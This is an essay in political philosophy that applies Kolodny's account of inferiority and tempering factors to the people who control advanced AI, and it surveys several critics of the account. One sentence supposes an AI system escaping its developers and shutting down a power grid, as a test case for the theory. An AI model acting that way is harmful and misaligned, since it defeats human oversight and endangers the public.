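# Tempering Factors: Whether Power over Advanced AI Can Be Reconciled with Equal Standing

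## Claims against inferiority and the factors that temper them

Tempering factors are features of a social hierarchy, or of its setting, that make a lower position in it less objectionable, or not objectionable at all. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny, a political philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that people have a claim against standing beneath others in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard. He uses tempering factors to explain why this claim is grounds for condemning slavery but not schools, courts or cabin crews.

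The account applies wherever a few people decide for many, and so it applies to the controllers of advanced AI. These are the executives, directors, controlling shareholders, trustees and officials who decide how developers train, use, release or withhold the most capable systems. If Kolodny is right, whether everyone else can remain their equal while they hold that power depends on which of the factors can apply to their position.

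### Three kinds of claim

In this theory, a claim is a demand on another person or an institution. It gives them an especially stringent reason to comply, and if they do not, the claimant normally has a complaint. Wilson's (2024) review of the book, also titled *The Pecking Order*, describes two broad kinds of claim that Kolodny takes as given. Claims to improvement are demands that others make one's situation better, for instance by providing material goods, physical safety or a chance at a job, as long as the help is not unfair to anyone else and does not burden the helpers too much. Claims against invasion are demands that others not use or damage one's body, and perhaps some of one's property, without consent or a good impersonal reason.

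Kolodny adds a third kind of claim, the claim against inferiority. This is a person's claim not to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy, and it can hold even where nobody has violated a right or lost a benefit.

The main argument for adding claims against inferiority rules out other explanations of a common complaint against the state. Liberals and libertarians disagree about much of what the state should do, but both tend to think that it owes the people under it a special justification. Unmet claims to improvement can't explain this demand, because it would remain even if the state did as much for everyone as it fairly could. Force does not seem to explain it either. As Wilson reports the argument, most of the force that an ideal state uses or threatens is defensive, and many of its activities involve no threat. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, reports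 two further steps. Kolodny thinks that a much simpler justification would suffice for the state's force than the elaborate conditions philosophers usually propose. He also holds that people could still ask a state that used no force to justify itself.

The structure remains. In a passage that Sharp quotes, the state has "vastly superior, final and inescapable, power and authority over you", yet it consists of other people in robes and badges.

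This kind of argument depends on its list of alternatives being complete. Sharp leaves open whether someone could treat power, authority and regard as goods to distribute, in which case the complaint might be a claim to improvement after all. His larger worry is that claims to improvement rest on the familiar interest in living well, while Kolodny names no comparable interest beneath the claim against inferiority. A reader may therefore prefer to doubt the convictions the argument starts from.

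Kolodny answers that the case is cumulative. He considers corruption, discrimination, unequal liberty and the demand for democracy, sets aside the other explanations of what is wrong in each case, and finds the same objection left over. This is a respectable way to argue for a basic moral claim, since such a claim can't be derived from a more basic one. But the theory is most persuasive to people who already sense that an objection remains. It gives little reason to reconsider to someone who thinks that a perfectly fair and gentle autocracy would wrong no one.

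### Power, authority and regard

On this account, a hierarchy can consist of an inequality in power, authority or regard. Power is the ability to affect people, including by shaping their surroundings and options. Authority is the ability to issue commands that others in fact follow. Regard is favourable treatment by others, such as "respect, courtesy, and a willingness to serve interests" (Kolodny, quoted by Wilson).

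Regard needs more explanation than the other two because so much of it is harmless. *Hierarchy and Anarchy* (Valliere 2025), a doctoral thesis that restates Kolodny's lists closely but argues for anarchism against his conclusions, distinguishes esteem from consideration for persons. Esteem is for a particular quality or achievement, such as skill on the flute. A person can merit it, and weaker players normally have no complaint when a better one gets more. Consideration is something people owe one another simply as persons. It covers courtesy, concern for someone's interests, trusting what they say by default, and noticing that they are there. When some people get more of it because of a trait such as race or lineage, the disparity is almost always unmerited.

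Such a disparity can exist without any difference in power. In an example from Kolodny's *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), a society announces harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaults on white people than for assaults on Black people, and both sets of punishments deter equally well. Black people are then no less safe than white people and no less able to do anything, but they still have lower standing.

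An inequality between two parties makes one inferior to the other only under certain conditions, which Icardi (2025) lists in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*. The parties must interact, or at least belong to a common society. They must also be natural individuals, meaning human beings rather than companies, states or other collectives. A person can therefore be inferior to the people who make a corporation's or ministry's decisions, but not to the corporation or ministry itself. Anyone who applies the theory to an institution has to identify those people first.

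The mere capacity to interfere with others does not make them inferiors either, according to Kolodny. He differs here from republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit, who hold that a person is unfree whenever someone else could interfere at will. Icardi retells a story about a gentle giant who could overpower a whole community but has no wish to, and who goes off to live on a nearby hill. Republicans generally agree that the giant dominates the community. For Kolodny, as Icardi reads him, its members are nobody's inferiors, because inferiority requires power that someone exercises. On Valliere's slightly broader wording, it is enough that the stronger party endorses the asymmetry or that the weaker party submits to it. This difference matters for anyone who holds a great deal of power but makes little use of it.

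Power takes two forms in the theory. One person can have power over another, as a master has over a slave. A person can also have more power than someone else over third parties in a group to which both of them belong. Kolodny illustrates this second form with hitchhikers in a prejudiced society, where drivers often stop for white hitchhikers and never for Black ones. A driver who goes past does not seem to interfere with anyone's choices, and the white hitchhiker may have no power over the Black one. But the white hitchhiker has a power to get drivers to stop that the Black hitchhiker lacks.

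Kolodny calls the extremes of these two forms of superiority bondage and caste. Bondage is the relation of slave to master, in which one identifiable person has unlimited power to command another. Caste is the ranking of whole populations. The book's examples, as Valliere gives them, are Brahmins and Dalits in India, and white and Black people in the American South during and after Reconstruction. A Dalit need not have a particular master, but every member of the higher caste individually has greater power, authority or regard. People have the same caste in every setting, cannot leave it, and never meet their superiors as equals in some other relation. Slavery has often combined bondage and caste. Other hierarchies are less objectionable the further they are from these extremes, and the tempering factors are the ways they can be further away.

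### Primary and secondary factors

Schoolteachers have authority over pupils and flight attendants have authority over passengers, yet few people think either violates equality. Icardi uses the flight attendant to illustrate a limit of context, since the authority exists only at a particular time and place. The teacher illustrates a limit of content, since a teacher can command only certain things.

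Limits of this sort are primary tempering factors. Most of them restrict an asymmetry, so there is less to complain about. Valliere counts six and reports two qualifications from the book. The first is that a single factor may be too weak on its own. For example, an encounter in which one person has the power of life and death over another can be objectionable even if it is brief. The second is that the factors accumulate, so several weak ones together may leave no ground for complaint.

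In Valliere's summary, Kolodny argues that the state has none of the six tempering factors. The state is an established structure, not a chance encounter. It has power everywhere within its borders at all times, and there are few limits on what it can command. Leaving one state is difficult and means entering another. No higher body can overturn a state's final decisions. Rulers and ruled are fellow citizens, but this does not temper the inequality, because if some citizens make the rules and others do not, it is unclear what other equality between them would matter.

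The secondary factors deal with asymmetries like this one, which people either cannot limit in the primary ways or have good reason not to. These factors attach to offices, which are stable positions whose holders make decisions for others through set procedures. An office is distinct from the person who holds it, so a judgeship remains after the judge retires. Valliere lists eight secondary factors, which brings the total to fourteen.

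| Factor | Kind | What has to hold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic character | Primary | The asymmetry arises by chance, in a one-off encounter | A stronger stranger pushes ahead in a queue, once |
| Context limitation | Primary | It exists only at certain times, in certain places or in certain roles | A flight attendant gives orders on board and nowhere else |
| Content limitation | Primary | There are limits on what the superior can do or command | A speed limit governs how people drive, not where they go |
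| Escapability | Primary | People can leave at will, at little cost, without landing in an equivalent hierarchy | A chess club member who dislikes the committee resigns |
| Downward equalization | Primary | A higher level of decision governs the unequal one, and people are equals at the higher level | Residents with one vote each can overrule the manager of their building |
| Egalitarian relationship | Primary | The parties stand as equals in some other recognised relationship | Passenger and flight attendant are fellow citizens |
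| Impersonal justification | Secondary | The office exists for reasons that do not favour its holder, and no less unequal arrangement serves them as well | A court exists to settle disputes fairly, not to benefit the judge |
| Least discretion | Secondary | Office holders use no more discretion than those reasons require | An inspector grants permits on safety grounds and never as a favour |
| Equal application | Secondary | Those who exercise the power are subject to its exercise as much as everyone else | Legislators pay the taxes they vote for |
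| Upward unaccountability | Secondary | People subject to the power do not have to answer to those who hold it | A secret ballot keeps ministers from punishing hostile voters |
| Downward accountability | Secondary | Those who hold the power must answer for its use to the people subject to it | A mayor has to explain a decision to residents, who can impose a penalty |
| Equal influence | Secondary | Everyone subject to the power has as much opportunity as anyone else for informed, autonomous influence over its use | Citizens have equal votes and equal chances to persuade one another |
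| Equal consideration | Secondary | The institution treats those subject to it with equal regard | Penalties for assault do not vary with the victim's race |
| Equal citizenship | Secondary | Influence is equal and also meaningful; treatment is equal and also good enough | Every vote counts the same and can change policy, and public services reach a decent standard for all |

Sharp also distinguishes vertical from horizontal secondary factors. Vertical factors concern the relation between people who hold office and people subject to it. They are meant to ensure that being subject to the state does not make someone subordinate to the individuals who run it. Impersonal justification, least discretion and equal influence are vertical, and equal application and the two accountability factors fit the same description. Horizontal factors concern the relation between citizens. Equal consideration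 is horizontal because officials who protect one ethnic group promptly and another slowly set some citizens above others, even when the officials gain nothing by it.

In Valliere's account, equal citizenship combines equal influence and equal consideration, and adds a required minimum of each. A government that neglected all its citizens equally would satisfy equal consideration but not equal citizenship, which also requires that it treat them well. Similarly, giving everyone an equal vote that decides nothing would satisfy equal influence but not equal citizenship. Kolodny treats citizenship as special because the state regulates every other relation in its territory, which makes a person's standing as a citizen their most fundamental standing towards others.

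### Objections to counting an equal relationship elsewhere

Unlike the other primary factors, egalitarian relationship does not reduce the asymmetry at all. It points instead to an equality somewhere else. Valliere regards this as handwaving. An employer has massive power over an employee, and to Valliere it seems immaterial that both are citizens of the same state. Likewise, if one person suffers from white supremacy and another benefits from it, the fact that both are rich does almost nothing to temper the racial hierarchy between them.

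The objection works against relying on this factor alone. On an aeroplane, other factors do most of the tempering, since the flight is short and the crew can command little. Shared citizenship tempers less in a job that fills most of someone's waking week, under a manager who controls their income. Kolodny's treatment of the state supports this, since common citizenship tempers nothing there while some citizens simply rule the rest. The factor seems to help only where the equal relationship is important enough to weigh against the unequal one, and where the unequal one does not undermine it.

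Wilson makes a different criticism of Kolodny's treatment of equal relationships. For Kolodny, these relationships are valuable here because they guard against hierarchy. Wilson suspects that people have a direct claim to them, because human beings are vulnerable to one another and need assurance, built up over time, that others will not try to subordinate them. If that is right, a society that tempered all its hierarchies could still owe its members equal relationships.

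### How many factors a hierarchy needs

The book did not make clear how many of the fourteen factors a given hierarchy needs, as Kolodny concedes in his replies. The philosopher Giulia Bistagnino had worried that if impersonal justification were sufficient, a benevolent regime of experts could be acceptable without any elections. Kolodny's clarification, which he offers as a simplified version of a more complex story, regroups some of the factors.

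Episodic character, context limitation, content limitation and escapability become "quantitative" factors, which determine how severe an asymmetry is. Impersonal justification and least discretion become "depersonalizing" factors, which bring a person's situation closer to what it would be if they were not under another human being at all. If an asymmetry reaches a first threshold after any quantitative tempering, people have a complaint unless both depersonalizing factors hold. If it reaches a second, higher threshold, they have a complaint unless both factors hold and there is also sufficient equality at a higher level of decision.

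Kolodny suggests that flight attendants and professors reach the first threshold but not the second. A student therefore has no complaint about being under a professor who marks work on its merits, though passing or failing may matter a great deal to that student. The student does have a complaint if the professor sells grades, because the power has become personal. The higher levels of the state are above both thresholds, so even an honest and restrained government needs equal influence. Kolodny doesn't say how to measure either threshold. A new kind of power has to be compared with the cases he gives, and people who agree on the theory could still disagree about where it falls.

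### Rotation and access to office

Two familiar remedies for hierarchy are not among the fourteen factors. One is rotation, the practice of replacing office holders at regular intervals. Sharp cites pages 138 to 140 for Kolodny's discussion of it, which the table of contents places in the eighth chapter, "The State and the Secondary Tempering Factors", but rotation is not one of the eight secondary factors that Valliere counts. Sharp says that rotation shortens the time anyone spends under a particular person's power, and thinks that Kolodny is too dismissive of it.

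The other remedy is a fair chance to hold the superior position oneself. Equality of opportunity comes up in connection with escapability, but Valliere says explicitly that there it means an opportunity to leave the hierarchy, not to reach its top. The third part of the book covers access to desirable positions. There, according to Sharp, Kolodny uses the claim against inferiority to explain equality of opportunity, among other commonplace ideas. On this account, people can demand equality of opportunity because hierarchy is objectionable. Whether it also makes a hierarchy less objectionable to those who had their chance and ended up at the bottom is a separate question.

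## Whether tempering removes the wrong or only outweighs it

A tempering factor could make a hierarchy less objectionable by removing the complaint against it or by only outweighing that complaint. Someone who follows a doctor's orders, under an arrangement that doesn't put patients beneath doctors, has nothing to complain of. Someone who puts up with a military governor because the alternative is worse continues to have a complaint, but has decided to live with it. The controllers of advanced AI may have good reasons for holding their power. If those reasons remove other people's complaint, the controllers owe them nothing more for it, but if the reasons only outweigh the complaint, the controllers still owe them something.

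### Four things a factor might do

Suppose a country's parliament has set up a lottery to decide which young adults must serve in the army. An officer reads out the numbers but has no say over who goes, and the officer's own number is in the drum too. A conscript may hate serving and think the war is a mistake, but it is hard to see how the officer stands above the conscript in any way the conscript could object to. If that is right, the lottery cancels the complaint against inferiority, because there is no objectionable relation between them.

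Now suppose the officer can choose whom to send, but only for six months and only to posts inside the country. Conscripts then have a weaker complaint than if the officer could send them anywhere for years, but one person still picks them at will.

When a wrong is only outweighed, the people wronged have as strong a complaint as before. If an enemy army is two days away and there is no time for a lottery, an officer might conscript anyone who looks useful for as long as the war lasts. The approaching army may justify this, but it does not change the relationship between the officer and the conscripts, who are as much at the officer's mercy as they would be in peacetime.

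Finally, the officer might pick people at will with no emergency, while the state compensates them by paying them well and sending them to university afterwards. Some may end up better off than if the officer had passed them over, but they have still spent years under someone who could do as he liked with them.

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether anyone still owes the conscripts something afterwards, such as an apology, a remedy or a search for another way to raise an army. Valliere holds that a moral complaint demands restitution and, where possible, steps to prevent the same thing from happening again. So if someone owes these things, the complaint was still there. Philosophers use the term "moral residue" for what is left of a claim after someone rightly overrides it. In a 1978 example by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty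 cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker acts rightly but still owes the owner for the furniture. If the owner had said beforehand that any passing hiker could burn it, the hiker would owe nothing for it.

After the lottery, nobody owes the conscripts anything for having been under the officer's command. After the emergency, the state owes them an acknowledgement that this is not normally an acceptable way to choose people, and it owes everyone a proper procedure before the next war. The well-paid conscripts already have something like a remedy, which they would not need if they had no complaint.

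The test can mislead. The state may owe lottery conscripts their lost wages, but that debt comes from a claim to improvement, not from anyone's having stood above anyone else. The absence of an apology also doesn't prove that a complaint is gone. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, points out that a complaint can be addressed to someone even when no one has done wrong. A state may be the only body able to end a dependence that nobody meant to create, and people can demand that it act without blaming anyone.

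The duty to look for alternatives is the least reliable sign that some of the wrong remains. An impersonal justification holds only if every less unequal arrangement would work less well, so people who rely on one have to keep looking for alternatives even if it cancels the complaint completely. A duty to repair what has already happened is better evidence that some of the wrong remains.

Kolodny's view of remedies suggests that compensation is not a form of tempering. Alexandratos, in *Anthropologies of Social Life and The Critique of Relations of Inferiority*, doubts that the tempering factors are sufficient. As Kolodny reports the criticism, the factors neglect the material and symbolic frameworks in which people deal with one another. Kolodny replies that if some people have more influence over those frameworks, the natural remedy is to make that influence equal. If the frameworks give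 some people greater power or regard, the natural remedy is to change them. Both remedies would end the inequality rather than compensate people for it with some other good.

### How weakening can add up to cancelling

The wording of *The Pecking Order* also suggests that tempering does more than outweigh the wrong. In a sentence that Sharp quotes, the factors "bound, contextualize, or transform" inequalities, which then "count less, or not at all, as objectionable relations of inferiority". Pettit quotes a similar description of tempered asymmetries as "not a bad, or less of a bad". Both passages describe a complaint that is cancelled or weakened, rather than one that keeps its full force but is outweighed.

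*Moral equality and social hierarchy* (Van Wietmarschen, 2024) makes the same distinction. A police force or civil service may serve aims important enough to outweigh some of the burdens on the people in it. Separately, tempering factors may "undercut" objections to the institution, for instance because its authority is narrow or easy to avoid.

Kolodny can mean two things by a complaint that does not count at all, as van Wietmarschen also notes. Sometimes he writes as if a sufficiently tempered inequality is still a social hierarchy, though an unobjectionable one, and sometimes as if it is not a hierarchy. Van Wietmarschen sees two problems for anyone who says that moral equality requires social equality. The demand for social equality would make nearly every relationship objectionable, including good music lessons, if every inequality of power, authority or regard is a hierarchy, and it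 risks being trivial if only objectionable inequalities are. Kolodny's list of factors could avoid both problems, but only if he can explain why these particular factors make an inequality acceptable.

Factors that each only weaken a complaint can together remove it if they work by reducing the asymmetry, because a complaint may begin only once the asymmetry is large enough. Suppose that an asymmetry has a size of 10 and that people start to have a complaint at 4. Limits of time and place that reduce the asymmetry to 6 weaken the complaint, and an easy exit that reduces it further to 3 removes the complaint. If each factor instead took away a fraction of the complaint itself, the complaint would keep shrinking but never disappear.

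This reasoning fits the quantitative factors but not impersonal justification and least discretion, because in Kolodny's simplified theory an asymmetry above the first threshold must meet both. If the officer fills the ranks at whim, the conscripts still have a complaint, however good the reason for the officer's post. So a hierarchy should not be judged by how many of the fourteen factors it has.

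The simplified theory seems too rigid about partial success. Officials who nearly always keep to the reasons for their office surely subordinate people less than officials who never do. The book allows for this. Sharp quotes it as saying that tempering can leave people "not, or at least less, subordinated" to those who run the state.

### Submitting to a reason and not to a person

A limit on power changes a relation in an obvious way, but a good reason for an office seems more like something that outweighs a complaint. Valliere lists the reasons Kolodny thinks best. The office may improve everyone's situation as far as fairness allows, protect people's bodies and property, or prevent relations of inferiority in other parts of life. These are all benefits, and one might expect a benefit to leave the complaint in place, as the approaching army did.

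The best answer starts from the point that people have a claim against standing beneath another person, not against having to do unwelcome things. A flood can force a family from its home without making anyone the family's superior. If the officer's decisions follow from reasons that do not favour the officer, and would have been the same with anyone else in the post, then a conscript who obeys is submitting to those reasons, and the officer only announces what they require. Pettit quotes Kolodny, who describes the aim as making the state's power, even if it remains alien, "no longer that of a superior". Kolodny contrasts this with the hopeless project of turning the state's commands into commands each citizen gives themselves.

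This answer depends on both impersonal justification and least discretion. A reason for having an office shows only that somebody should hold the power. A country under attack may have good reason to hand control to a gifted general, who then runs it on whims and grudges. Everyone else is still subject to the general's will, so the reason for the appointment only outweighs their complaint. Least discretion ties each decision, and not just the existence of the post, to the reasons for having it. It is plausible that people submit to those reasons rather than to the general only if the general's decisions are tied to them in this way.

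Pettit has a related idea about citizens who lose a political decision. If a government builds a prison near someone's home, that person should have good reason to think it was just tough luck, meaning that the system, working properly, would have made the same decision even if no official had been hostile. A spiteful minister does not fail this test if the prison would have gone there anyway. Kolodny's condition looks stricter. In Pettit's paraphrase, officials must exercise their power only in the service of impersonal reasons, so a minister who acts from spite violates this condition even if the spite changes nothing.

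One difficulty with this answer is that somebody has to decide what the reasons require, and two honest officers can disagree about that. Valliere finds it artificial to separate an office from its occupant, because the habits people form in a post become part of who they are. Organisations also tend to expand their aims, which makes it hard to tell when an official has gone beyond them.

Admittedly, submission to a reason comes in degrees. An officer who reads out lottery numbers uses almost no judgement, while one who decides who is brave enough for the front uses a great deal. The more depends on the officer's judgement, the less of the wrong the reason can remove, and the more of it the reason merely outweighs. This may be why Kolodny also asks for equality at a higher level of decision once a power is great enough, though some critics think that an immediate superior remains a superior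 even then.

### The benevolent master

Pettit thinks it unclear whether Kolodny's conditions are constraints that other people impose on officials or ideals that officials choose to meet. He points to a passage in Kolodny's book where equal influence "can rest on the disposition of people" who hold the greater power. If officials can meet the conditions through good intentions alone, perhaps a slave owner can too.

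The answer is clear under the test from the conscription case. If a man held people as slaves, fed them well, gave them orders only for their own good, and eventually freed them, most people would say he still owed them an apology. His kindness would have spared them other wrongs and might have partly compensated them, but it would not have removed their complaint about being enslaved.

Kolodny can agree. Slavery has no impersonal justification, because it exists for the master's sake and a less unequal arrangement, in which people run their own lives, would serve any decent purpose at least as well. The master's restraint also doesn't count as least discretion, which, as Valliere explains, presupposes impersonal reasons for the office. The master has no such reasons to follow.

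Pettit's own example, from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, is harder. Law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if subordination is the problem, Torvald could solve it by being entirely goodwilled towards her, and perhaps regretting that he has the power. But power that the stronger party neither uses nor endorses still subordinates a weaker party who submits to it, and on the list that Pettit takes from the book, submitting includes feeling grateful that the other person does not use the power. So if Nora is grateful for Torvald's restraint, she is still his inferior, however well he means.

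But suppose that Torvald never uses or welcomes his power and that Nora is indifferent to it. Kolodny then seems to have no objection to Torvald's relation to Nora, even though Torvald could change his mind tomorrow. Kolodny could still object to the law, since a state that gives husbands this power presumably shows less consideration for women than for men. Anyone who thinks that Nora also has a complaint about Torvald's position should conclude that a factor cancels a complaint only when it rests on something firmer than good intentions.

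### Tempering as far as possible

Valliere objects that Kolodny asks how little people must temper a hierarchy before nobody has a complaint. Valliere thinks Kolodny should ask how far they can temper it, even to the point where it stops being a hierarchy. Valliere would have people build in as many of the primary factors as they can, and gives these factors a priority that Kolodny does not.

Kolodny gives speed limits as an example of a limit of content. Valliere objects that controlling the means people use also controls their surroundings and options, which is power by Kolodny's own definition. A threshold that leaves the choice of means to the authorities may therefore allow too much power.

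If tempering factors can only weaken a complaint, some of it always remains, and somebody always owes more tempering. If they can cancel the complaint, nobody has a claim to more tempering after that point. Valliere accepts that there must be such a threshold. People cannot live without any inequality of power, and they do not object when a lover picks them up or an opponent beats them at arm-wrestling. There can be good reasons to temper power beyond the threshold, though they do not by themselves give anyone a claim to it. For example, anyone unsure where the threshold lies would be wise to leave a margin.

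Kolodny also requires that no less unequal arrangement would serve as well, which is a stronger demand than Valliere's phrase "how little" suggests. Valliere calls this stipulation "fairly explosive" and complains that Kolodny never returns to it. Sharp similarly concludes that, on Kolodny's principles, the state should have no more power than it needs to satisfy claims to improvement fairly, protect rights and restrain other hierarchies.

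The two positions still differ when a more equal arrangement would work slightly less well. Valliere would have a reason to choose that arrangement anyway, while Kolodny's condition doesn't require it.

### Why these factors and not others

Sharp's objection that Kolodny identifies no interest underlying the claim against inferiority applies to tempering too. Without knowing what is bad about inferiority, it is hard to say why a short flight, a good reason and a secret ballot should all make it less bad. Sharp asks why being under someone's power and receiving less regard are the same kind of ill, and why the same factors should temper both. Escapability shows the difficulty, because an employee who resigns escapes the manager's power but will still face low regard based on race in the next job.

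Sharp mentions two possible foundations without endorsing either, which would lead to different accounts of tempering. If hierarchy is bad because it damages people's agency or their ability to flourish, a good reason for an office can outweigh the damage but not remove it. If hierarchy is bad because it denies people the respect they are due, a good reason can remove the wrong, since an official who gives orders for reasons that favour nobody need not treat anyone as a lesser person. The foundation in respect fits Kolodny's wording much better.

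Kolodny does not take it up, and he doubts that any such reduction succeeds. Kolodny (2024) calls noninferiority a "freestanding value". Pettit quotes a remark from the book that traces the dislike of subordination to the pecking orders of other social animals. This might explain why people mind being inferior, but it does not show whether they are right to mind or what should satisfy them.

The idea of submitting to a reason answers part of Sharp's objection without any deeper foundation. If the claim is against standing beneath a person, it makes sense that removing that person's will would answer it. Escapability is harder to explain this way, because someone who could leave a hierarchy but stays is still beneath the superior while they stay.

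If Zuehl (2024) is right in *Kolodny Against Hierarchy*, fewer things need tempering. He argues that all hierarchy consists in disparities of regard, which he prefers to call respect, and he thinks Kolodny's objection could apply only to hierarchies of one kind of respect, consideration. Van Wietmarschen's theory is similar in that it does not count brute differences in power as social hierarchies. He holds that social hierarchies consist of social norms that require people to value some members of a group more than others.

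Zuehl also challenges the use of slavery and caste as evidence, calling their wrongness "heavily overdetermined" in a passage that Pettit quotes. Slavery involves violence, theft and contempt as well as unequal power, so the conviction that it is wrong cannot show that unequal power is objectionable in itself.

If Zuehl is right, it is easier to understand why a good reason for an office can cancel a complaint, because tempering factors would change what an inequality of power implies about people's standing. An officer who chooses conscripts by a fair lottery shows them no less consideration than anyone else, whereas sending only the sons of the poor would show them less. Sharp's question about why power and regard belong together would also lose its force, because power would matter only through its connection with regard.

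The theory has more trouble with an officer who holds everyone in equal regard but picks conscripts according to mood. The conscripts seem to have a complaint, since years of their lives depend on one person's mood, yet the officer looks down on nobody. Kolodny can explain the complaint directly, as one about untempered power. Someone who follows Zuehl could answer that deciding by whim what happens to people is itself a failure of consideration. That would also explain the complaint, but it would stretch the idea of consideration to cover much of what Kolodny means by power.

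## What power the controllers of advanced AI hold, and over whom

Tempering matters only if AI controllers stand above other people. This is less obvious for them than for a slave owner or a government. A developer's chief executive can't arrest anyone, and many people the executive's decisions affect have never used the product.

On Kolodny's view, power may be objectionable even without force, because force is not what people object to in the state. His draft paper *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, written before the book came out, applies this point to firms, which can have an asymmetry of power and authority without any police.

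### The people behind the organisation

People can be inferior only to other human beings, and Kolodny calls it a category mistake to rank anyone against Procter and Gamble. But a footnote in the same paper adds that when a family collectively owns a slave, the slave can be inferior to each member, because each has power through belonging to the family. Similarly, no director on a company's seven-member board can release an AI model alone, but each has a vote on the release and outsiders have none.

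One way to identify the controllers is to look at who can determine a single decision, such as whether a developer should sell a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. The chief executive decides, the directors can overrule or dismiss the executive, and whoever chooses the directors can replace them. In an ordinary company the shareholders choose the directors, and sometimes a founder holds most of the votes. In other companies trustees choose some of the directors. Government officials are also controllers if they can forbid the sale or demand the model for their own agency. An engineer who tests the model on instructions is not a controller, and neither is a pensioner whose fund owns a few shares, because the decision would be the same whatever they thought.

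This test is rough. Senior engineers may have some control without the title if they settle questions that never reach the executive, such as which answers to reward in training. A shareholder may have decisive votes and never use them. Inferiority requires that someone exercise the power, endorse it or submit to it, but a shareholder who deliberately keeps those votes plausibly endorses the power they give.

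The people in these positions also change. Kolodny discusses restaurant servers who live on tips and so depend on the goodwill of one customer after another. He suggests that if one permanent customer would be the server's superior, then each successive customer is the server's superior for as long as they are the customer. By the same reasoning, a new chief executive takes over the old one's superiority along with the job.

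An AI system cannot be anyone's superior on this account, however capable it is, because it is not a human being. A clerk in a benefits office who does whatever the software recommends is not the software's inferior. Any complaint against inferiority has to be about people, such as the manager who told the clerk to follow the software or those who decided how it would assess claims.

A republican could argue that an AI system nobody controlled could still dominate people. Pettit defines an agent as a system that can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. He has companies and teams in mind, but many AI systems plausibly fit the definition. He also thinks that agents who cannot be anyone's superior can still dominate people. For example, a team of lifeguards would dominate swimmers if it had unlimited power to decide who was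 fit to swim.

Kolodny would have to describe that case differently. He agrees that people can object to interference by collective and artificial wills, but he treats these objections as claims to improvement or claims against invasion. If an AI system escaped its developers and shut down a power grid, people would have many grounds for complaint, but they would not be the system's inferiors. This seems right for a theory about equality between persons, though it means that the claim against inferiority covers only part of what people fear from AI.

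### Deciding what a model will do and who may use it

Suppose controllers decide that a model will not discuss the doses of a certain drug. Everyone who uses the model loses an option, and no user can do anything comparable to the controllers in return. This is power over persons, which on Kolodny's account need not involve invading anyone's body or property.

The people who control advanced AI usually hold power without authority, because authority works through commands and their models usually give advice. If a model recommended having two witnesses for a will and nearly everyone took its advice, the people who shaped that advice would have gained a lot of power but no authority. The distinction is less clear when an employer orders staff to do what a model tells them. A warehouse worker who gets every task from a model is certainly under someone's authority. Most of that authority belongs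 to the employer, but the people who control the developer share in it if they decided what the model would tell workers to do.

This power seems fairly mild under another of Kolodny's distinctions. A dispatcher tells drivers where to go and when to arrive, while traffic regulations let drivers choose their own destinations and travel safely. Most restrictions on a model are more like traffic regulations, since they rule out some uses but leave users to pursue their own purposes.

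Alexandratos objects that the means people receive are never neutral. In her example, a philosophy teacher assigns only white male philosophers and runs competitive debates. The teacher doesn't tell students which careers to pursue, but the class influences which ones they choose and how they approach them. A model that always suggested suing before mediation could have a similar effect on people who quarrel with their neighbours. Power over means can therefore also affect ends, though much less directly than a dispatcher's orders do.

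Controllers also decide who gets access to advanced AI. Kolodny counts the power to withhold goods as power over a person, so controllers who can cut off a research group have power over its members even while the group still has access. If they set conditions on that access, they also have some authority over the group, because they can tell it to stop a line of work or lose access.

How much authority a developer has over its customers depends on how closely it supervises them. Kolodny considers a lender who promises to renew a short-term loan if the borrower runs the business prudently. He thinks the borrower presumably has no right to a democratic say in the renewal, arguably because the lender does not closely supervise the business and the borrower largely sets their own goals. A customer who only has to avoid a few forbidden uses is in much the same position. A customer is more like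 an employee if the developer's staff approve each project and review its progress.

Decisions about access can also leave some outsiders with more power than others. If controllers give a powerful model to one bank and refuse it to another, the first bank's managers can do things in the market that their rivals cannot. These managers have more power than their rivals, though they may have no power over them, and the controllers have power over both groups.

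### Keeping a system for oneself

Controllers who use an unreleased system themselves may have power only in this comparative sense. Suppose a developer's directors use such a system to plan a campaign for a new law, and it makes them far more persuasive to legislators than anyone else. A woman who opposes the law has no such help. The directors have done nothing to her, but they have more power than she has over third parties in a society they all belong to. They would also gain power over her if they used the system to search everything she had published for something embarrassing.

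An exchange between Icardi and Kolodny helps with the first of these cases. Icardi argues that Kolodny's theory has trouble with inferiority where there is no identifiable superior. She prefers Dorothea Gädeke's account, which distinguishes interpersonal domination, where the victim faces a particular dominator, from systemic domination, where social norms and practices disempower people. Kolodny replies that his theory already includes his best guess at what Gädeke means, which is that some people have greater power than others, so long as the advantage is enduring rather than episodic. Because the people with the advantage may have no power to affect the others at all, he thinks one might call them a dominant group, but not a dominating one.

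Directors who kept the best systems for themselves would be a dominant group in this sense. A single lead of a few months might be too brief to count as enduring. But if each new system gave the same people another lead, their advantage would endure.

On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, people can be dominated without knowing it, but to be inferior they presumably have to register the stronger party's power in some way. The woman would then not be the directors' inferior if they never told anyone about the system. On Valliere's wording, the directors' own endorsement of the asymmetry would be enough to make her their inferior. Valliere's version seems better, since it would be strange if controllers could get rid of a complaint by hiding what it was about.

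### People who never use the product

Suppose a woman applies to rent a flat from an agent who uses a model to screen applications. She has no agreement with the model's developer and may not know the model exists. If most agents in her city use it, a change in how it treats gaps in employment could affect where she can live.

Kolodny's reply to Alexandratos addresses this indirect influence. The shared frameworks she has in mind include language, social practices, values and economic structures. Kolodny grants for the sake of argument that these frameworks profoundly affect people's lives. He holds that people with more opportunity than others to influence the frameworks have asymmetric power over others through them.

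This makes the applicant's case much easier to classify. Controllers who can change how the model judges applicants have power over her, even though they act through an agent and a screening process. In another of Alexandratos's examples, a manager breaks no rule but judges workers by their competitiveness and constant presence at work, and so tends to rate a man above an equally competent woman with a family. Whoever sets the standards for a model that thousands of managers use can disadvantage many more people in the same way.

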